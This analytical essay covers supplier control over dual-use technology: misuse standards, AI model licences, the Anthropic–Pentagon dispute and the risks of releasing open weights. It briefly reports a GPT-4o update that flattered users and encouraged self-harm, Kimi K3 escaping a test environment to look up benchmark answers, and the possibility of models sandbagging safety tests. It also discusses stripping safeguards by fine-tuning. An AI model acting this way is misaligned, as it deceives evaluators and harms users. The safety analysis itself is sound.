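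Hackers can also exploit a supplier's ability to disable its products remotely. On 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russian hackers got into the network that the satellite company Viasat had built to maintain its customers' modems. They sent commands that wiped the memory of tens of thousands of modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and thousands of German wind turbines lost their remote monitoring. A kill switch in every radio bridge would give attackers a similar opportunity, including against the hospitals and villages that use the bridges. Requiring two separate organisations to approve any mass shutdown would make such an attack harder, but it would also slow the response to real misuse.

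## Who decides which uses count as misuse

A supplier that can refuse a customer or disable a product still has to decide which uses to stop. When SpaceX disconnected Russian drone crews, it left Ukrainian crews online, although both used Starlink for much the same thing.

### Four standards of misuse

People may call a use misuse because it departs from the supplier's purpose, breaks the supplier's terms, violates the law of the supplier's state, or wrongs its victims. Often all four reasons apply, as when a fraudster writes scam letters with a chatbot. In a war, a use can be misuse by some of these standards but not by others.

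Suppose a German company makes a small drone for filming, and its terms of sale forbid arming it. A Ukrainian crew uses one to drop a grenade on an invading tank. A Russian crew gets an identical drone through a trader and drops a grenade on a cyclist in Kherson.

| Standard | Ukrainian crew, tank | Russian crew, cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| The company's purpose | Misuse | Misuse |
| The company's terms | Misuse | Misuse |
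| German and EU export law | Lawful supply, with any licence required | Illegal supply |
| The wrong done to victims | Not misuse, on most views | Misuse |

Both crews armed a filming drone, so the company's purpose and terms give no basis for treating them differently. Export law separates them by where the drone went, so whether a use counts as misuse depends on which state's law applies. Since September 2024 China has barred its exporters from knowingly supplying civilian drones for military use by anyone, so a Chinese maker that knowingly supplied either crew would break the law. Export law also doesn't cover every wrongful use. The German company's export would still have been lawful if the Ukrainian crew had attacked the cyclist.

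Judging misuse by the wrong done to victims is harder when the victims are soldiers. The laws of war forbid deliberate attacks on civilians but let soldiers on both sides attack each other, whoever started the war. Michael Walzer defended this equality in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), arguing that ordinary soldiers don't answer for their government's decision to fight. Jeff McMahan rejected it in *Killing in War* (2009). He argued that people who defend themselves against an unjust attack have done nothing to lose their right not to be killed, so the aggressor's soldiers wrong them even when those soldiers follow the laws of war. If McMahan is right, a Russian attack on a Ukrainian tank is misuse too, and a supplier has to judge which side is in the right. That was easy enough in Ukraine, but in many civil wars a motor maker would have little idea which side that was.

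The supplier's purpose is the weakest of the four standards. A farmer who uses a filming drone to find lost sheep departs from its purpose but wrongs nobody. Purpose matters mainly as evidence of what the maker designed and tested the product to do. The supplier's terms give customers advance notice of what it objects to, but the supplier writes them alone and can change them. Laws bind competitors equally and usually come from a public process, but the user may be a government whose own law permits the wrong, as Falun Gong members alleged of the Chinese authorities in their case against Cisco. Harm to victims is the main reason to care about misuse, but nobody is responsible for measuring it before each sale.

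### What enforces a use restriction

A use restriction is a term in a contract, licence or policy that forbids certain uses. Its force depends on how the supplier provides the product.

If a buyer breaks a no-weapons clause in a sales contract, the seller can stop supplying that buyer or sue for its losses. But a grenade attack costs the seller almost nothing, so the seller may recover little unless the contract sets a penalty. The clause also doesn't bind later owners, as Infineon found with its "No Russia" clause. In the United States, the seller can't use patent rights to enforce the clause against them either. Lexmark, a printer company, sold discounted toner cartridges on condition that customers used them once and didn't pass them on. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the Supreme Court held that Lexmark's patent rights in each cartridge ended when it sold the cartridge, so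 Lexmark could enforce the condition only as a contract, against customers who had accepted it.

The provider of a hosted model usually has a contract too, but it can cut off a misuser it catches without suing.

A developer that publishes a model's weights has to rely on the licence. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on the sharing platform Hugging Face in January 2026. They looked for model cards, which describe what a model can do and where it fails; acceptable use policies, which list forbidden uses; and licences, which grant legal permission to use and copy the model.

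| What the 500 models had | Share |
|---|---|
| A model card | 99.6% |
| Safety information in the card | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 85.0% |
| A permissive open-source licence | 61.4% |
| An acceptable use policy | 21.2% |

Documentation varied by developer, with Meta and Google disclosing more about safety than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. Popular models were no better documented than obscure ones.

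Chae and colleagues argue that permissive licences leave almost no room for limits on use. Their main example is Apache 2.0, the most common licence in the sample. It grants broad rights without conditions on use, doesn't require users to accept it, and lists everything they must do when they pass the model on. It doesn't expressly forbid use restrictions, but under these terms a developer that publishes a separate list of forbidden uses has already given permission for them. Qwen models, 19.2% of the sample, are in roughly this position. Most carry Apache 2.0, while Alibaba's usage policy is on a website that neither the model cards nor the licences mention.

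This is a legal argument rather than a court's ruling, but it seems right about Apache 2.0. A custom licence that includes the restrictions avoids the conflict but has other weaknesses. Software licences rest on copyright, and Chae and colleagues think model weights probably don't qualify for it, because copyright requires a human author. Without copyright, the developer needs a contract, and American courts have generally been sceptical of terms that a website links to without giving users proper notice. Even a developer with a good contract has to find the misuser, who may be running the model offline in another country.

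Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache 2.0 rewritten for AI models, with the use policy as part of the licence. They accept that lawsuits would be rare and suggest other pressures, such as requiring people to acknowledge the restrictions before downloading and having platforms remove models that people repeatedly misuse. The licence could help against a company with assets and a reputation, but a fraudster would agree to the terms and ignore them. The survey counts documents rather than cases of misuse, and they leave open whether better documents reduce misuse.

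### ArduPilot

ArduPilot is free autopilot software that volunteers and companies have developed since the late 2000s. It can fly a drone along a planned route or hold it steady when the radio link drops. The developers' code of conduct commits them not to knowingly help anyone weaponise a vehicle that runs ArduPilot.

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks it had smuggled close to several Russian airfields. Ukraine said the drones hit 41 military aircraft, while American officials estimated about 20. The technology site 404 Media reported that the drones ran ArduPilot, and Chris Anderson, one of the project's founders, recognised it in footage of the attack.

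Ukraine's use of ArduPilot in the attack was not a misuse under the software's licence. ArduPilot uses the GNU General Public License, which lets anyone run the program for any purpose and forbids people who pass it on from adding restrictions. The code of conduct applies to the developers, so it could stop them from answering a weapons builder's questions but couldn't stop him from using the code. The attack conflicted with the developers' purpose, but someone who judges misuse by the wrong done to victims would have little reason to object, because the targets included bombers of types that Russia had used to fire missiles at Ukrainian cities. However, the licence also lets Russian engineers download and use the same code.

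### Meta's Llama licence

Meta's acceptable use policy for its Llama models prohibited military applications, warfare and espionage, and the licence made compliance a condition of use.

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper about ChatBIT, a model they had built to answer military questions, based on an early 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They had fine-tuned the model on only about 100,000 military dialogues and hoped it could eventually help with intelligence analysis and command decisions. The paper doesn't establish that any army unit used the model. When journalists reported on it in early November 2024, Meta said that any use of its models by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Meta could not take the weights back, and a lawsuit against a Chinese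 military institute would have had little chance of success.

Days later, Meta announced that it would let American defence and security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir use Llama. It made similar exceptions for Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in 2025 for several more allies in Europe and Asia. Meta argued that the United States and its allies would be safer if American open models became the world standard.

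After Meta changed its policy, an American officer could use Llama to summarise intelligence with the company's permission, while a Chinese officer doing the same work would be misusing it. The policy now banned this kind of use only for some users, rather than for everyone. This is coherent if Meta thinks one side deserves help. But the original ban had probably restrained American contractors, who have lawyers and government customers to worry about, more than it restrained the Chinese researchers.

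### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Meta relaxed its terms by choice. Anthropic kept two restrictions when its own government demanded that it drop them.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without a human decision.

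In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic kept its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance but agreed to remove most of the others. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right, a promise to stay within the law would give little protection against them.

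On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

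Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Media reports identified that operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The morning after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

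Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August 2026. She found that Anthropic could not do what Michael feared. Once the Pentagon has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the requests, alter the model or shut it down, and the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The two restrictions therefore existed only in the contract. Anthropic kept much less control over this version of Claude than a provider normally has over a model it hosts.

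Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also held that the designation did not fit the law it was based on, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. Government lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Lin wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose a supplier other than Anthropic.

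The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority read the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 as broader than the law in Lin's case. The Act covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that the person's motives don't matter. Anthropic has no kill switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't use an old version forever.

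Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" in the statute meant deliberate deception, because it appears alongside words such as "sabotage", and Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings differ partly because the laws do. Lin also looked mainly at the copy the Pentagon already had, while the appeals court looked mainly at later versions. Both descriptions of the technology seem accurate. It is less clear how well the Pentagon's tests would reveal a hidden change. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too "enormous and opaque" to evaluate like hardware, but they offered no evidence that the existing tests were inadequate.

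The judges disagree more directly on free speech. Lin found that the government had acted because of Anthropic's public statements. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term. Hegseth's announcement supports both findings, since he complained about Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and also demanded unrestricted lawful use.

On 13 October Anthropic petitioned the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Clearinghouse still listed the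 case as ongoing in mid-November (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*), so Claude remains excluded under the 2018 law for now.

### Private refusal and state authority

The government's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". His organisation, the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the appeals court. The court took seriously the danger that an over-restricted model might stop working during an operation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

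The argument against letting suppliers set their own limits on use gets stronger as the number of suppliers grows. If a drone has parts from 40 companies and each sets its own limits, a commander has to check 40 policies before every mission, and some of them may conflict. Companies also change their limits when their interests change. OpenAI removed its blanket ban on military use in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons a year later. Soldiers can't plan around rules that a company may rewrite next month, and civilians can't rely on such rules for protection.

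Anthropic replies that it never tried to run military operations. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. OpenAI's quick deal suggests that the government could still get AI models for its systems. Michael's best evidence of a veto is his account of a December 2025 meeting, where he says Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a restriction. A commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a phone call, but the Pentagon would have had to call only about uses the contract otherwise prohibited. The offer therefore loosened the restrictions.

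The arguments for letting suppliers refuse apply beyond this contract. A supplier often knows better than its customer where a product fails. Laws can lag years behind a technology, and governments sometimes do terrible things. Bruno Tesch's customer was part of his own government, and a court still held him responsible for knowingly supplying the gas. A supplier that may never refuse its government can't avoid taking part in such wrongs. Refusal is also a modest power, because it withdraws one company's product and leaves everyone else free to sell.

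A supplier's refusal protects victims poorly. It does little for them if a competitor takes the contract, and the supplier chooses whom to protect. Anthropic's surveillance restriction covered Americans. The company's terms did not treat the same surveillance of foreigners as misuse in the same way, though the intrusion would be similar.

Suppliers seem entitled to decide what they will take part in, and states to decide what everyone may do. A supplier's limit is easiest to defend if the supplier announces it before the sale, keeps it narrow enough for the customer to plan around, and enforces it openly. A secret shutdown during a battle would fail that test even for a good cause. The state has a strong case for buying from another supplier, and a reasonable one for compelling supply under a law that courts can review. It has a much weaker case for stopping unrelated companies from dealing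 with a supplier that refuses, because few suppliers could then risk refusing anything. Congress could also set its own limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, which would bind the Pentagon and every supplier and settle most of the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth.

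## Releasing a model's weights

Anthropic could not alter the copy of Claude that the Pentagon had installed, but the Pentagon still depended on the company for the next version. Someone who downloads an open-weight model may never need its developer again, and can keep, change and share the file even if the licence forbids it. A developer that wants to prevent misuse therefore has to do nearly all of that work before releasing the weights.

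### What the developer gives up

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models it published that August. If a serious fault turned up, OpenAI could publish a corrected model, but the copies people had already downloaded would keep working. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that people were downloading the larger model more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

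The developer also gives up the monitoring, filters and customer checks that a host relies on, so the only safeguards left are those trained into the weights.

After release, the developer can still take the model off its own page, warn users, ask sharing platforms to remove harmful versions, and tell others about misuse it sees on its hosted service. But Tse and colleagues accept that if the developer later finds the model unacceptably dangerous, the response has to come mostly from others, such as platforms and those who defend the likely targets.

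An example with invented numbers can show how much this changes the decision. Suppose a model brings 10 units of benefit a month for three years. It has a 5% chance of having a dangerous skill, which would cause 5,000 units of harm over the three years if the model stayed available. Another three months of testing would catch the skill 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. A host would notice the harm after a month and withdraw the model, but a developer that had published the weights could not withdraw it.

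| Expected value | Supply now | Test for three months first |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 110 | 271 |
| Hosted model | 336 | 312 |

For open weights, supplying now gives 360 − (5% × 5,000) = 110. Testing first gives about 271: a 96% chance of going ahead with 33 months of benefits left, worth about 317, minus a 1% chance of about 4,583 in harm. Testing therefore more than doubles the value of the open release, but it leaves the host slightly worse off, because the host can correct its mistake with little loss. The two rows shouldn't be compared with each other, since open and hosted models have different benefits. Hosts also have good reasons to test, because real hosts may take much longer than a month to notice misuse, and some harms happen all at once.

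### Naming the likely misusers

A developer has to decide whose misuse it is testing for, because a model that adds nothing to a weapons laboratory's knowledge might still greatly help an amateur. Zhang found that developers often leave this choice vague, which makes their results hard to interpret or compare.

Zhang proposes describing each possible misuser by six attributes. The table applies them to two invented examples.

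| Attribute | Fraud gang | Government weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Can run a model that somebody else has prepared | Can retrain a large model |
| Prior domain knowledge | Knows fraud, but little about software | Employs specialists |
| Organisational capacity | Five people | Hundreds of staff |
| Operational infrastructure | Rented servers | Laboratories and data centres |
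| Financial capacity | Thousands of dollars | Many millions |
| Time horizon | Weeks | Years |

Developers would write these profiles down before testing, much as medical researchers register how they will analyse a trial before they see the data. Otherwise, a developer that disliked its results could decide that the attacker it had imagined was unrealistic.

The two misusers call for different tests. For the gang, the developer would measure whether the model makes fraud cheaper or more convincing. For the weapons programme, the developer would ask specialists whether the model solves problems they couldn't solve themselves.

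Open release makes the gang's lack of technical skill matter less. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can modify a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A lack of equipment still limits misuse. People without a laboratory can do little with instructions for growing a pathogen. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to pose most of the risk from these models. Fraud doesn't require a laboratory, and it often doesn't require a very large model either.

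### Testing after hostile fine-tuning

Some people will retrain a published model, so testing the version that the developer plans to publish shows only the minimum that a misuser could get from it. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more in larger models. The usual tests are therefore more misleading for larger models, which matter most.

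Before releasing gpt-oss, which it had already delayed over safety concerns, OpenAI tried to measure how dangerous a malicious user could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. OpenAI's researchers acted as a hostile and very capable user, training one version of the model to be as good as possible at dangerous biology and another at hacking. They then compared both versions with other open-weight models and with o3, OpenAI's leading hosted model at the time.

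The retrained versions still did worse than o3, sometimes by small margins, and OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level in both fields. Zhang reports that on one test of practical laboratory knowledge, the larger gpt-oss model scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The team concluded that gpt-oss might slightly extend what open-weight models could do in biology but did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI's internal safety advisers agreed that the model had not reached the "High" level, and the company published it.

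This was a demanding test, because few misusers have OpenAI's expertise or computing power. But OpenAI itself chose the tests, the risk level and the comparison, and it had a commercial interest in the outcome. The test also used the methods of 2025. Researchers keep finding ways to make existing models more capable, and anyone who kept a copy of gpt-oss can apply techniques invented after OpenAI made its decision.

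Few developers had reported even this much. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten popular language models released in 2025, one from each of the ten organisations with the most model downloads.

| Safety measure | Models whose reports mention it |
|---|---|
| Choosing or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Testing after hostile fine-tuning | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
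| Staged release | 0 of 10 |
| Ways to trace copies and modified versions | 0 of 10 |

These figures describe what developers disclosed, and a developer may have taken measures it did not report. However, outsiders have little other evidence for judging whether a developer was careful.

Even thorough tests provide weak reassurance. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian MPs in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". That month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that its Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Models can also distort their own test results. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot,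 escaped from a test environment in August and looked up a benchmark's answers online. Such cheating inflates a score, but a model that detects a safety test could just as well score below its real ability.

### Comparing the model with what people already have

The developer then has to compare the test results with a baseline, because the decision depends on marginal risk. Tse and colleagues would scale the scrutiny to the result, from a simple evaluation for a release well below the best closed models to the most intensive testing, with outside auditors, for one more capable than them.

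The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart made such a comparison when they tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a company's network, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In tests on exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.AI, scored 24%, according to TechInformed. On 41 tasks involving part of the Chrome browser, K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so on 20 tasks on average. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, also reports a gap and attributes it less to knowledge of hacking than to reliability over long operations.

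On these figures, K3 was well behind the best closed models but ahead of at least one comparable rival. The scores alone don't show whether its marginal risk is small, because the agencies had switched off the American models' safeguards, which members of the public can't do. They found that K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A hacker can't necessarily get the same help from the American model that scored higher, because the version on sale may refuse and its provider may close the account. The baseline for marginal risk should therefore count hosted models with their safeguards on, as well as any access that a misuser can buy from illegal resellers. A developer that compares its model with closed models whose safeguards are off will underestimate the risk its release adds.

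Companies have also made different decisions about which models need safeguards. In 2025 Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 because the model might help people make biological or chemical weapons. *Beyond the Binary* notes that by July, DeepSeek's R1, whose weights anyone could download, was outscoring Opus 4 on combined capability benchmarks. General benchmarks are a poor measure of skill in biology, so R1 may not have been as dangerous, but no common standard required DeepSeek to test for this.

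### Safeguards that survive modification

Developers can build a lasting safeguard into the weights in two main ways. They can train a finished model to resist tampering, or they can keep material that teaches a dangerous skill out of the training data so that the model never learns that skill.

Tamper resistance has a poor record so far. Casper and colleagues report that inventors often say their defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers tested the defences, the best lasted only a few hundred training steps. The longer-lasting defences tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Some researchers instead try to confine a risky skill to a separate part of the model, which the developer can withhold at release, but they have shown this only at small scale.

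Filtering the training data has produced better results. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data from which they had removed text related to biological threats. These models knew much less about the subject than unfiltered models and did as well on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) about the subject, more than ten times as much as defences added after training could withstand. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Also in 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that filtering out material on weapons of mass destruction had cut a model's score on harmful questions, measured relative to random guessing, by a third, with no significant loss of useful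 abilities.

Filtering has limits too. A model that never learned a dangerous fact can still use it if somebody supplies the text. The O'Brien models were also hundreds of times smaller than the largest open-weight models, and nobody knows whether larger models need stricter filtering. OpenAI filtered some of the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues interpret the company's own tests as showing that this was ineffective. They think filtering works best when it removes a whole scientific field, and less well for a narrow topic or a general tendency such as rudeness. A misuser may be able to run even thousands of training steps in minutes for tens of dollars, so collecting suitable data could be harder than the training itself.

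Hacking skill is especially difficult to filter out of training data because it overlaps with ordinary programming. In October 2026 Moonshot published an unusually direct measurement of this with its announcement of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. The company had noticed the model getting better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it hacking. It traced the skill to security material in two later stages of training and removed that material before preparing the open release. In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model received a program's source code, the finished program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in software such as Linux. It had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's choosing.

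| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3. An attacker who can keep trying loses little from that. Maier calls the reduction more modest than Moonshot's presentation suggests, and the figures support this. The comparison also measures the model as Moonshot released it, so it doesn't show how much of the missing skill retraining could restore. The O'Brien result gives little reassurance on this point, because those models were never trained on the filtered material, while Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on an existing model that could already solve a third of the tasks.

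The cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it, which matters under Moonshot's own release principle. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) quotes the company's aim not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. Few developers have stated a rule this clear or published the numbers behind it. But the rule counts closed models as part of the frontier without accounting for their safeguards. It would also let any number of developers release models that match the frontier, however dangerous the frontier had become.

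### Staged and partial release

A developer that is still unsure can widen access step by step. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, and then more people got access through Z.AI's hosted service. Z.AI planned to publish the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This was a considerable change from a year earlier, when the company's report on GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five measures that Casper and colleagues looked for. Z.AI helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which cites GLM-5.3 as a good example.

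The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full if the risk would be acceptable even after hostile modification. It should restrict or stage access to a yellow-zone model and suspend the release of a red-zone model. The framework recommends lower boundaries than for hosted models, because publication exposes the model to every kind of misuser at once. It leaves their exact position to judgement, based partly on how well a society could withstand the harm. This is sensible but gives a developer under commercial pressure a lot of discretion.

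Staged release is useful because the developer can change its mind at every step except the last. Partial release is an attempt to avoid the last step altogether.

- **Verified downloads.** *Beyond the Binary* suggests giving the weights only to approved researchers, as medical databases such as UK Biobank do with genetic data. The weakness is leaks, as with Meta's first LLaMA model.
- **Controlled research environments.** Researchers study the model on somebody else's computers without being able to copy it. Leaks are less likely, but the owner decides who gets in.
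- **Split models.** Part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest stays with the developer. Messages between the two slow it down, and Casper and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how easily a user could reconstruct the missing part.
- **Encrypted models.** Users hold the whole model but need the developer's help to run it. Current methods can handle tens of millions of parameters, while Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion, roughly 100,000 times as many.

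Only the first two are practical for large models today. Both suit scientists better than small businesses, which often want a model they can adapt and run without asking anybody.

### Recording the decision

A written record of the decision whether to release a model's weights lets others judge that decision later. A useful record would contain the misuser profiles, the test results, the chosen baseline, the remaining doubts, the names of the people who approved the release and any objections. Tse and colleagues mention proposals for a committee to govern open releases and an emergency plan for problems that appear afterwards. They also recommend repeating the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, the training methods or the tools the model can use.

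A published safety policy doesn't guarantee that a company will publish an assessment of each model against it. *Beyond the Binary* points out that when Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, it published no assessment of them against its own safety framework, and that the framework didn't require it to. An internal record of such an assessment would at least allow a court or regulator to examine what the company knew while it could still have withheld the model.

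### Observed misuse

The best-documented misuse of open-weight models involves images. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They also mention thousands of language models that people have altered to disable safeguards, and some adapted for malicious tasks. The misuse of image generators is strong evidence against developers who released them without precautions, because the harm is severe and investigators can link it to particular families of models. Because of this misuse, Casper and colleagues examined six image and video generators, and found that only two had reports that mentioned choosing training data for safety.

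The evidence on hacking is less specific. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using automated hacking programs, originally made to test an organisation's own defences, together with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Such resellers sell unauthorised access to hosted models. The agency said the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploited no new weaknesses.

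This finding confirms that criminals use open models, but it doesn't measure how much any one release contributed. The agency mentioned open models and resold access together, without saying how many attacks involved each. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't have started the rise, because Moonshot didn't announce it until late October. To blame a particular release, an investigator would need to know which model the attackers ran and what they would have managed without it. Most victims can't even establish which model was used.

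The finding does expose a gap in how developers assess hacking risk. Moonshot asks whether its model extends the frontier, but the British agency describes attackers who gain no new abilities and instead attack more often and at lower cost. A model well behind the frontier can contribute to that if it is cheap to run and nobody can cut off the user. Developers could test for this by estimating what a typical attack costs with their model and with the alternatives.

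### The case for release

The freedom from supervision that helps criminals is also the main reason honest users want open weights. A hospital can run a model on its own computers, so patients' records never leave the building and no provider's staff can read them. A firm with a poor internet connection can work offline, and speakers of a small language can adapt a model that its developer never tested in that language. Nobody can switch the model off remotely, raise its price or withdraw it after a political quarrel. Hosted services can offer some of this under contract, but the customer has to trust the host to keep its promises.

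Releasing weights also benefits scientists. Some research into how models work internally requires the weights, and outsiders can check a developer's claims far more thoroughly with them. After DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Critics reply that controlled research environments would provide most of these benefits without publication. That works well for studies planned with the developer's cooperation, but a developer could keep out researchers it doesn't want, and it has little reason to help them find safety problems that would embarrass it.

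The effect on competition is harder to assess. Open weights let small companies build products without training their own model, which reduces the market power of a few large firms. *Beyond the Binary* concedes that there is little direct evidence of the economic benefit, and infers the benefit mostly from studies of open-source software and open science. Users still depend on a few developers for new models, since few organisations can afford to train one.

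The sharpest disagreement is over whether releasing weights helps defenders more than attackers. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations find flaws in their own software, including old programs that nobody has checked for years. Zhang replies that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them, and cites early polling in which experts thought AI might favour attackers in the short term. Supporters of release can answer that a maker who finds a flaw can fix it for all its customers, and that withholding the weights mainly hurts defenders, because criminals can buy resold access anyway. Hospitals and small software projects are also unlikely to be chosen for restricted programmes like the one for Claude Mythos Preview.

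Timing seems to matter more than either side acknowledges. A repair protects people only after they install it, which takes many organisations months. If defenders get a new capability through hosted models well before anyone publishes an equally strong open model, they have a chance to repair the worst flaws first. Casper and colleagues put the usual lag between closed and open models at six to 12 months. Moonshot's three-month lag could end before an organisation that updates its systems twice a year had installed the repairs.

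The defence argument is much weaker in biology. A software company can release a fix overnight, but a vaccine takes months or years to develop and distribute, and few people outside specialised laboratories need detailed help with dangerous pathogens. Filtering has also worked best for biology in experiments. A developer can therefore remove most of that knowledge from an open model with little effect on ordinary users, and would need a very good reason not to. Filtering out hacking knowledge removes less of the danger and more of what programmers want, so the developer has to rely more on delay and staged access.

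None of this gives much reason to hold back the great majority of open models, which are far less capable than the best ones already available. The difficult cases are the few models that would give many people a dangerous ability for the first time. A developer can release such a model later but can't take it back once it is released, so serious doubt about it favours waiting. The argument for waiting weakens as the delay grows and testing stops producing new information, because the people who would benefit from the model go without it in the meantime.

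### EU rules for open models

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including developers based elsewhere. Providers normally have to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence, and makes its weights, architecture and usage information public, is exempt from the first two duties but must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence limited to research or non-commercial use doesn't qualify for the exemption.

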